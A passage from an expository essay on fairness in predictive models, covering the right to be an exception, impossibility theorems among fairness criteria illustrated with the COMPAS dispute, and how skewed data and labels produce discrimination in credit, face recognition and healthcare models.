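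Cen and Raghavan use the term individualisation for fitting a rule more closely to a person's circumstances, for example by adding relevant features. With unlimited data, extra features can't raise the lowest achievable error, but with limited data they can make predictions worse. In one of their examples, a health model assesses patients by comparing them with similar past patients. Adding each patient's height and weight at every earlier age leaves fewer similar past patients for comparison. The bank would have the same problem, because each new yes/no question doubles the number of possible kinds of applicant but adds no past loans.

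With enough features, every record would be unique, so no two people with the same record would have different outcomes. But the bank would have no past borrower with the same record as a new applicant to learn from. It would have to decide which past borrowers were similar enough, and different choices would give the same applicant different scores. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Binns (2020) points out in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that a model with finer features still generalises, because it treats everyone with the same features alike.

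Cen and Raghavan also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from things that nobody can know at the time of the prediction, so some doubt remains until the outcome is known. For example, a borrower may fall ill a year after the bank decides, and a student's results may depend on friends she has not yet met.

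They support this with the more ambitious argument that a computer is simpler than the world that contains it and so cannot predict every outcome. This is less convincing because it does not show that any particular outcome, such as repayment, is unpredictable, but the argument from later events is enough without it.

### Does misjudging an exception wrong them?

The 300 refused applicants could complain that the bank judged them by how other people behaved. In a hiring example from *differences that make a difference*, an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children makes the same complaint to an employer: "Don't judge me by my group!" Philosophers often discuss such complaints as claims to a right to be treated as an individual, but they disagree about what that right requires.

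Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, quote the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 definition, under which we treat someone as an individual if we take account of "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" to us. On this view the bank may generalise. It treated the 300 as individuals, even though it was wrong about them, if it used all the relevant information it could reasonably get, but not if it ignored payslips they sent in.

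Munch and Knudsen repeat Benjamin Eidelson's objection that this reduces a particular way of wronging people to a general duty to be careful with evidence. Eidelson thinks the duty is to respect people as autonomous, which includes recognising that they can act differently from others like them. *People are not coins* (2022) makes the stronger claim that using group probabilities inevitably violates the right to be treated as an individual. That would mean the bank wrongs all 2,000 applicants, including the 900 it approves who go on to repay, so the complaint would no longer be specific to exceptions.

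Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets the right as a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law. She does not rule out statistical prediction, but she sets three conditions for any feature that the authorities use as a predictor:

1. People must be able to control it.
2. They must be able to know that the authorities use it.
3. If it imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh them.

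Having a poor education or living in a high-crime area fails the first condition, however well it predicts crime. So on Jorgensen's account, accuracy does not determine whether a prediction wrongs someone. Her conditions are specific to criminal law, and private lenders do not have the state's power to search or imprison people.

Beeghly, in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, doubts that any interpretation of this idea can explain what is wrong with stereotyping. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) suggests a more practical test that weighs who the rule misjudges, and how many, against the cost of making it more accurate. If a cheap check of payslips would identify 200 of the 300, the bank would struggle to defend refusing them without one, but its mistakes are harder to condemn if no affordable check exists.

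When the bank misjudges someone who is an exception to its rule and belongs to a protected group, their membership in that group may not be the reason. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) warns against concluding from one person's unfair treatment that it happened because they belong to a particular group.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a new right concerning decisions that rely on learned rules. Under this right, a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before imposing a harmful decision, they should rule out that the person is an exception, taking more care when the possible harm is greater.

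The right to be an exception depends on harm, individualisation and uncertainty. The decision-maker first considers harm, meaning how badly the decision could hurt the person. Individualisation is whether the rule uses enough relevant information about the person and was trained on enough relevant data. Uncertainty is the doubt that remains even after individualisation. In an extreme example, a government has to decide at birth whether to confine a child for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder. Even if the model used everything knowable about the newborn, too much would remain uncertain to justify so great a harm.

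This right requires a careful decision, which may still be mistaken. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate it even when the coin happened to give the right answer. It can be impossible to prove whether a decision was correct. For example, a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail before trial can't prove that he would have come to court. Cen and Raghavan suggest that people could instead challenge a decision by showing that the decision-maker neglected one of the factors. The decision-maker could reply that a better procedure would take significant resources or harm others disproportionately. The person could then win by proposing an alternative without those drawbacks.

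Under this proposal, the bank could not answer a complaint just by showing that its rule is right 80% of the time. But Cen and Raghavan do not specify how to measure harm or how certain a decision must be, so their framework does not settle whether the bank may refuse the 300. They also advise decision-makers to choose the less harmful option when in doubt, which is hard to apply when either mistake would hurt someone. For example, a defendant kept in jail may lose his job, but releasing him may put a victim at risk.

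### Human judgement and repeated mistakes

Replacing the model with people would not remove exceptions, because people also generalise. A loan officer who trusts applicants with steady jobs is generalising from other borrowers she has seen. Liu and Liang (2020) quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer: "what appears to be an individualized analysis is simply an aggregate of stereotypes". In their example, someone hears one person call another "sweetie" and concludes that the two are a couple. The evidence seems specific to these two people, but it supports that conclusion only through a generalisation about who uses the word.

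People can take into account facts that a form has no box for, while most models accept only a fixed set of inputs. This advantage is one reason to consider human review as a safeguard.

Cen and Raghavan also see a difference in how human and model mistakes repeat. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 30% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only about one creditworthy applicant in 400. If they all use the same model and the same records, they will refuse the same 30%, and those people won't be able to borrow from any of them. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the lenders one at a time would not reveal the problem. Loan officers can share a prejudice, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but they are likely to vary more than a single model's.

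Whether people who are exceptions to a learned rule have a moral complaint can depend on whether they have alternatives. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on algorithmic fairness describes an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that one lender's arbitrary refusal is not in itself a moral concern, but can become one when it shuts a person out of borrowing altogether. The entry adds that this can happen even if the lenders buy different products, provided the developers trained those products on the same flawed data.

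## Why errors can fall unevenly on groups even with sound data

A rule's exceptions can be more common in one group than in another, even if the data are accurate and nobody involved is prejudiced. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, presents three theorems about this, which concern the task itself, the limited number of training examples, and the family of rules. Than compares groups by the ratio of their error rates. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 51% and 50%, but in the first case people in one group are twice as likely to suffer an error as people in the other.

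### A group that is harder to predict

Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, and 1,000 of them belong to a group whose repayment is hard to predict from the records. The irreducible error is 20% in this group and 5% among the other 9,000. The best possible rule makes 200 mistakes in the group and 450 outside it, so its overall error rate is 6.5%.

The bank cannot bring the group's error rate below 20%, so to make the rates equal it would have to raise everyone else's to at least 20%. It would then make at least 2,000 mistakes. The 1,350 extra mistakes would all fall on people outside the group without helping anyone in it, which is an example of levelling down.

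Than's theorem about the task covers other ratios too. Let e be the group's irreducible error and r the error rate outside the group divided by the rate inside it. If r is at most 1, every rule satisfies

average error ≥ r × e

The limit holds because an average of two rates can't be lower than the smaller one. If r is at most 1, the smaller rate is r times the group's rate, which is at least e, so the average is at least r × e. If r is above 1, the limit is r × e multiplied by the share of people outside the group. Equal rates mean r = 1, which gives the 20% in the example. For the bank's best rule, r is 1/4, so the limit is 5%, a little below the actual 6.5%.

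This holds for every rule, whatever data or algorithm produced it. It also holds for measures of harm other than errors, as long as they are never negative and even the best rule does the group some harm. The second condition fails if the bank counts only the creditworthy people it refuses, because approving everybody would reduce that count to zero in both groups.

The 20% error rate also depends on what the bank records. Suppose all 1,000 people in the group have the same record and 800 of them would repay. The bank then checks their payslips and can split them into a subgroup of 800, of whom 775 would repay, and a subgroup of 200, of whom 25 would. If it approves only the first subgroup, it makes 50 mistakes instead of 200. Both groups now have an error rate of 5%. Better information has removed the conflict between equality and accuracy, though the bank has to pay for the checks.

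### A family of rules that suits some people badly

Than's theorem about model classes uses the same inequality, but e is now the lowest error that any rule in the chosen family can achieve for the group. Suppose a hospital predicts an illness from age. In one group the illness is most common among the youngest and oldest patients, while in the other patients the risk rises steadily with age. A straight-line model might be wrong about at least 15% of that first group, even if fitted to that group alone. Any straight-line model with equal error rates across groups would then be wrong about at least 15% of all patients, however much data the hospital collected.

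The limit applies only to rules in the family. If a curve would be wrong about only 5% of the group, the hospital can lower the limit by allowing curves.

A family can also cause unequal errors that this theorem does not cover. Suppose members of one group repay whenever they earn over 20,000, and everyone else repays whenever they earn over 30,000. Each group has an income threshold that predicts repayment perfectly, so e is zero for both and the theorem sets no limit. But no single threshold is perfect for both groups, and a bank that minimises its total mistakes will tend to choose the threshold that suits the larger group.

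### Limited samples

The remaining theorem concerns problems in which some rule is right about everybody, so there is no irreducible error. Than proves that every learning algorithm has such a problem on which the ratio of error rates is on average at least 1/4. To keep the ratio from becoming huge when the group's error rate is tiny, Than replaces any rate below a chosen floor, c, with c. Than concludes that no algorithm can consistently avoid unequal performance when data is limited.

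That conclusion does not follow, because equal performance means a ratio of 1, which is above 1/4. An algorithm that tosses a coin for each applicant is wrong half the time in every group, so its ratio is 1 on every problem, provided the floor is no higher than one half.

To prove the theorem, Than names a group in which everybody has the same label, divides everyone else into at least twice as many kinds as there are training examples, and assigns each kind a label by coin toss. With 9,000 loans as training examples, there would be at least 18,000 kinds, and the algorithm would never see at least half of them. It can only guess the labels of those kinds, so on average it is wrong about at least a quarter of the people outside the named group. This is a version of the no-free-lunch argument. The hard cases lie outside the named group whether that group contains 1% of people or 99%, so the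 proof does not show that small groups are harder to learn.

We can still conclude that accurate data does not guarantee error rates that are both equal and low on every possible problem. A sensible algorithm would quickly learn the label that everyone in the named group shares, and its error rates would then be unequal. To equalise them, it would have to mislabel at least a quarter of the named group too.

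This result is for the worst case, which gets harder as the data grows because Than's construction always has more kinds of people than the examples can cover. On a fixed problem, more data helps. If the named group is 10% of people and everyone else falls into 18,000 equally common kinds, an algorithm that remembers every kind it has seen would be wrong about roughly 32% of those other people after 9,000 loans, but only about 0.6% after 90,000.

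Than also claims that strict fairness between groups may require exponentially many examples. The claim rests on a corollary that the worst-case average error is at least c(1 − s)/4, where s is the named group's share of the population. The floor only affects how the ratio is calculated afterwards, so it cannot change how many mistakes an algorithm makes, although Than treats a high floor as a strict fairness requirement that slows learning. The corollary also holds when c is 1. If the group is 10% of people, the worst-case average error is then at least 22.5% for any number of examples. This limit on accuracy applies whether or not anyone tries to equalise errors.

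Small groups often do suffer from a shortage of examples, but for a simpler reason. With fewer examples, there is a weaker guarantee that the rule that fits them best is close to the best rule in its family. Suppose the bank picks a separate conjunction of its fourteen yes/no questions for each group. With 8,100 loans from the larger group, the chosen rule is guaranteed to be within 3.1 percentage points of the best conjunction. With 900 loans from the smaller group, the guaranteed limit is 9.2 points. These are upper limits, so the actual gaps may be much smaller. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) gives an example from hiring. Fewer women than men hold leadership positions, so employers have less data on professionally successful women, and predictions about female applicants are less reliable as a result.

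Than warns against reading the theorems as proof that work on fairness is futile and suggests recording better features, collecting more data on small groups and using richer families of rules.

### The COMPAS dispute

Than's theorems concern one measure at a time. Other results show that several measures of fairness conflict with each other. These results grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not use race as an input.

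In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers pointed out that the scores were calibrated for each group.

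Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed the statistics on both sides. According to the records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7, so these factors explained only part of the gap in wrong labels.

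The disagreement had precedents in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once (Matsui Smola and Smola, *The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026).

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a tool flags people it predicts will reoffend, so a flag is bad for the person who gets it. Half of one group reoffends, and a fifth of another. In both groups the tool flags 80% of the people who reoffend, and 80% of its flags are correct.

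| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag in the group with the higher base rate. Nobody chose this difference. It follows from the base rates once the other two figures are equal. If p is the base rate, v the share of flags that are correct and t the share of reoffenders the tool catches, then

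false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

A randomly chosen member of the group has a p × t chance of reoffending and being flagged. The ratio of correct to wrong flags is v to 1 − v, so the chance of being wrongly flagged is p × t × (1 − v)/v. Dividing this by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same v and t, their false positive rates can be equal only if their base rates are equal, the tool makes no wrong flags, or it catches no reoffenders.

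A designer can equalise the false positive rates by giving up one of the other equalities. To lower the first group's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of flags correct, the tool could make only 25 wrong flags and 100 correct ones, so it would miss 400 of the 500 people who reoffend. If the tool instead had a 20% false positive rate in both groups and still caught 80% of reoffenders, it would make 160 wrong flags and 160 correct ones in the group with the lower base rate, so only half of its flags there would be correct. In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that matching the false positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

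Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of those who do not. If x and y are the same in both groups, then

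0.5 = 0.5x + 0.5y

0.2 = 0.2x + 0.8y

Subtracting gives 0.3 = 0.3(x − y), so x − y must be 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone else 0. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. This holds for any way of assigning scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

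The bank's model from the first section is an example. It is calibrated in both groups. The repayment rate is 83% in group A and 75% in group B. Borrowers who repaid have an average score of 86% in group A and 80% in group B, while those who defaulted have an average score of 70% in group A and 60% in group B.

Requiring the tool to flag the same share of each group creates further conflicts. Suppose its error rates are also equal, so it flags a share t of reoffenders and a share f of everyone else in both groups. It then flags 0.5t + 0.5f of one group and 0.2t + 0.8f of the other. These are equal only if t equals f, which means that a flag carries no information. A score calibrated within groups can't have the same average in both groups either, because its average in each group must match that group's base rate. Matsui Smola and Smola prove general versions of all these conflicts.

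They also prove that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a model as fair. If the recorded features of two groups differ in any way, the model always violates some criterion outside the checklist, even if the base rates are equal. However, any statistical difference between the groups counts as a violation in their proof, even a difference in average height, so a violation need not be unfair to anybody.

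### How nearly can a model satisfy them?

The criteria can't all hold exactly, but the gaps may be small enough to accept. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness a model with calibrated scores must share out among the criteria. For a yes/no outcome, the total is

mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

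The bank model's mean squared error is 0.13. Group A makes up 62.5% of the borrowers who repaid and 50% of those who defaulted, a difference of 0.125, so the total is 0.13 × 0.125 = 0.01625. Because the model is calibrated within both groups, the whole total comes from differences between the groups' average scores among borrowers with the same outcome. Those averages differ by 0.06 among borrowers who repaid and by 0.10 among those who defaulted. Elzayn and Goldin weight each gap by how common the outcome is and how evenly the groups are mixed among the people who have it. The weights here are 0.1875 for repayment and 0.05 for default, which gives the same total, 0.06 × 0.1875 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01625.

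The bank could close these gaps by making the scores less well calibrated within groups, but the total would shrink only if the predictions became more accurate. In tests on the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and that the total grew when accuracy fell. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, so a small total does not guarantee that every gap is small. The identity is simpler for yes/no outcomes than for continuous ones. Elzayn and Goldin construct an artificial example with a continuous outcome in which an imperfect score meets all the criteria, even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

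Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that model builders rarely need exact equality, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable in some uses. Through calculations and experiments on five real datasets, they found many possible models for which error rates and the share of flags that were correct were nearly equal across groups, even when base rates differed moderately. Limited resources, such as a fixed number of loans or interviews, could make such models easier to find.

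For example, suppose the base rates of reoffending are 50% in one group and 40% in another. If the tool flags 78% of reoffenders in the first group and 82% of its flags there are correct, its false positive rate is 17.1%. If it flags 82% of reoffenders in the second group and 78% of its flags there are correct, the rate is 15.4%. All three measures then differ by at most 4 percentage points between the groups. If the second group's base rate is 20% instead and the other percentages stay the same, its false positive rate falls to 5.8%, compared with 17.1% in the first group.

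Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a model can approximately meet their three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' findings, because "approximately" can cover fairly large differences when the tolerance is a few percentage points.

How small a gap looks also depends on how one measures it. Suppose base rates are 50% and 20%, the tool still catches 80% of reoffenders, and 95% of its flags are now correct in both groups. The false positive rates fall to 4.2% and 1.1%, a gap that a tolerance of 5 percentage points would allow. But people who would not reoffend are still four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Greater accuracy cannot change this ratio as long as v and t are equal across groups, because they cancel out of the equation and leave only the base rates.

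### Are these criteria requirements of fairness?

The theorems show that certain statistics can't all be equal across groups. This makes fairness impossible only if fairness requires all of those equalities. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on algorithmic fairness quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu's objection that inferring the impossibility of fairness from the theorems is "mistaking the map for the territory".

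In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) examines eleven criteria and argues that at most one of them, calibration within groups, is necessary for fairness. He imagines that each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

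In room A, twelve people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten people have 60% coins and ten have 40% coins. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled. Ten people in each room then get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% of the time in room B. The algorithm violates every criterion except calibration, even though it ignores the rooms and uses the labels as well as possible. Hedden concludes that violating the other criteria does not make an algorithm unfair.

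The example also illustrates Than's theorem about the task. The irreducible error is 20% in room A and 40% in room B, because room B's coins are less predictable. Equalizing the error rates would require deliberately guessing worse in room A. Than would consider the difference in error unfair, while Hedden does not.

Hedden acknowledges that race and sex are unlike rooms, because they affect people's lives and the features that models use. He also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, for example if a model relies on proxies for race. His argument is therefore not a reason to stop measuring error rates.

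*People are not coins* objects that each coin's label describes that coin alone, while learned models predict what one person will do from data about other people. It concludes that Hedden's argument does not apply to most machine learning, where the other criteria may still be necessary for fairness. The objection weakens the analogy but does not show that any of those criteria is necessary. In Hedden's second version, a perfectly calibrated algorithm predicts something like loan default, and people again go to rooms at random. The algorithm may still have unequal error rates between rooms, but it is hard to see how it would treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

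Lily Hu argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration by race does not determine what a score means for a particular person, who also belongs to many other groups. A score calibrated for group B can be too high for its younger members and too low for its older ones, just as a score calibrated overall can be wrong within each group. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group.

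Hinsch argues that the only statistical requirement of procedural fairness is that predictions be equally reliable in every group. False positive rates describe people who will not reoffend, but when a court decides, it knows only whom the algorithm has flagged, not who those people are. Hinsch gives the example of an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb, and argues that security staff cannot be expected to act on what only he knows. But the algorithm in Hedden's example would fail this requirement, since its predictions of heads are more reliable in room A. Hinsch also treats unequal error rates as a question of distributive justice, so the conflict between the measures remains as a conflict between procedural fairness and distributive justice.

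Much of this disagreement is about whom to compare. One can compare people with the same score and ask whether they are equally likely to reoffend, or compare people who will not reoffend and ask whether they are equally likely to be flagged. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry notes that the principle of treating like cases alike supports both comparisons.

The entry also describes Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's proposal that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it for that group without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. This does not require equal error rates. If the group with the 20% error rate is disadvantaged, the bank would not have to make 1,350 extra mistakes about other people, but it would have to check payslips if it could afford to.

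### Are the base rates accurate and just?

The conflict between fairness criteria depends on the base rates in the data, which may be wrong because arrest records miss many offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half of each group reoffends, and the police catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded rates would be 40% and 30%, and the apparent conflict would come from the difference in policing.

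Accurate base rates can still reflect injustice. If past discrimination has left one group poorer, its members may default on loans more often, and a calibrated model will give them lower credit scores on average. The theorems still apply, but they do not show that society has to accept the difference. Hedden suggests that the best response may sometimes be to leave the predictions alone and change social conditions or the decisions based on them.

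Changing the base rates in a dataset does not change them in the world. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared to have reached parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study, which typically compares how employers treat similar applicants from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

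## How training data and labels produce discrimination

Errors can be unequal even when the data are accurate, but many of the best-known cases of discrimination by models began with data or labels that misrepresented people. More data of the same kind would have fixed some of these cases and made no difference in others.

### Too few examples of a group

When a group supplies few of the training examples, the model tends to learn a rule that suits the majority better, and its predictions for that group are less reliable. According to Hellström and colleagues, a bank may also refuse an applicant whom its model classes as a good risk because the model's confidence is below a threshold, and confidence is normally lower for groups with less data.

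The classic study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that classify people as male or female from a photograph. It used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and skin type. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Older test collections could easily hide such a gap. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection, so misclassifying a third of them would raise a program's overall error rate by only about 1.5 percentage points.

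Some facial recognition systems still make far more errors for some groups than for others. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec algorithm, which British police were using to search photographs of people they had arrested. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 police photographs, with equal numbers from each sex and ethnic group. At one threshold, searches for people who were not in the collection produced a false match for 0.04% of White, 4.0% of Asian and 5.5% of Black volunteers. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. A stricter threshold removed all false matches, but the algorithm then found 87% of the Black, 91% of the White and 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the collection.

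The laboratory tested the planned replacement on the same photographs (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). Over a wide range of thresholds, the new algorithm found everyone and made no false matches in any group. Differences reappeared only outside that range. So the faces and photographs did not make the Cognitec gap unavoidable. But these were mostly good photographs, and police typically search with images from sources such as CCTV and doorbell cameras, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the first test. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) also reports that gaps persist in the latest face recognition tests by the US standards agency.

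These tests measured finished systems, not the effect of different training data, so they do not show that under-representation caused the gaps. Buolamwini and Gebru mention that default camera settings suit lighter skin, which could also have caused them.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained for a task, such as finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and fine-tuned each one on eleven datasets of equal size, in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. But a model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data contained none from that source. A larger share did not reliably help groups that were rare in the original data or for which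 the original model performed poorly.

A better predictor was how differently the network represented the groups. A network converts each image into a list of numbers before making its prediction. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, no pattern in these numbers is more than ε more common in one group than in the other. If fine-tuning leaves the numbers alone, changing the groups' shares can change either group's accuracy by at most

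2ε + the change in overall accuracy

provided that accuracy gives equal weight to the ill and the healthy. If ε is 1 percentage point and overall accuracy changes by half a point, neither group's accuracy can change by more than 2.5 points. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by the type of X-ray view raised accuracy by two or three points. The effects were up to ten times as strong when fine-tuning could change the whole network or training started from scratch. Alloula and colleagues also warn that broad categories such as "non-White" can conceal differences within them.

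Results for faces are mixed too. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) found that training on a balanced collection more than halved the largest racial gap in true positive rates but modestly lowered overall accuracy. *SynthFaces* (2026) trained a model on balanced artificial faces. The model averaged 1.10 on a measure of racial inequality in missed matches, where 1 means equality, compared with 1.53 for a model trained on another collection, but it was less accurate overall. The collections compared differed in more than their balance, so these results do not isolate the effect of balancing. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) cites earlier evidence that balancing the number of people or images does not equalise accuracy, and investigates the brightness of faces instead.

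More data of the same kind helps if there are too few cases. In the earlier example with fourteen yes/no questions, ten times as many loans would lower the guaranteed limit for the smaller group from 9.2 percentage points to 2.9. But if the group's share of the data stays the same, its errors keep the same small weight in the loss, and if no rule in the family suits both groups, the learned rule will still favour the majority.

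### A label that measures the wrong thing

American hospitals and insurers use commercial models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these models at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The model did not use race. The programme was for the patients with the greatest needs, but the developers had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

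The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons include barriers to getting care, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because their care cost less, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the score that automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

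Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way but with different labels: total cost, the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total cost model and 26.7% under the chronic conditions model. Patients in the chronic conditions model's highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total cost model. This difference is a loss only if the aim is to find expensive patients rather than sick ones.

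The researchers also ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what changing the label can achieve.

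Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%.

More data of the same kind would not have helped, because even a model that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would, on average, rank Black patients below equally sick White patients.

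### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Sometimes the label measures the right thing but the records are wrong. Emory and Grossman point out that errors in large datasets often run in different directions and roughly cancel out. They don't cancel out if, for example, doctors regularly miss an illness in one group.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment that simulated underdiagnosis in one group of patients. The researchers changed a random 25% of the group's positive diagnoses to negative, trained models on the altered labels, and tested them on correct ones. They repeated this for eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a grouping of patients by age, sex, race or skin type. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the images contained little information about a patient's group, but it fell more when they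 contained a lot, mainly for the mislabelled group.

The reason is that a model's score combines what it has learned about each group:

score = P(ill | image, A) × P(A | image) + P(ill | image, B) × P(B | image)

Suppose an image shows signs that always mean illness. The records label group A correctly but list a quarter of group B patients with these signs as healthy. If the image also shows that a patient belongs to group B, a model trained on these records gives a 75% chance of illness. If the image reveals nothing about the group, and B makes up 20% of patients with these signs, the model gives 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 75% = 95%, because group A's correct labels offset most of the error in group B's labels.

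Medical images can contain information about a patient's race and sex. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models scored about 0.94 at distinguishing White from non-White patients in chest X-rays, but only 0.64 at distinguishing men from women in photographs of the retina.

Wrong labels do further damage if developers use them to choose the classification threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) trained models to classify breast density in mammograms, after corrupting the labels of images from one manufacturer's machines. When these images were the majority, the model found 89.8% of the truly positive ones if the threshold was chosen using correctly labelled images, but only 51.8% if it was chosen using mislabelled ones. The study grouped images by manufacturer, but the same could happen with any group that a model can recognise,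 including groups of people.

More data with the same errors would only reinforce the 75% figure. A smaller set of carefully checked labels could be much more useful, at least for choosing the threshold.

### Labels that record past decisions

In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that a computer program at St George's Hospital Medical School unfairly rejected women and applicants with non-European-sounding names. Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* explains that the program, which did the initial screening, was designed after an analysis of how staff had been choosing applicants. A learning algorithm imitates staff choices automatically if its labels are past admissions decisions. Training it on more decisions by the same staff would only help it imitate them more closely.

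An employer could instead train a model to predict how well people do the job. But the employer knows this only for the people it hired, just as a bank knows only whether its own borrowers repaid. Labels that exist only for the people selected are called selective labels. If a bank's loan officers have always refused members of group B without steady jobs, the records contain no outcomes for such people, and the model's predictions about them depend on its inductive bias.

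Selective labels can also make a group look more likely to repay than it is. Suppose the officers lent to members of group B only if they made a good impression in an interview, and did not record the impression. If 90% of those borrowers repaid, a model trained on their records would predict about a 90% chance of repayment for every member of group B with the same record, even if only 70% of them would repay.

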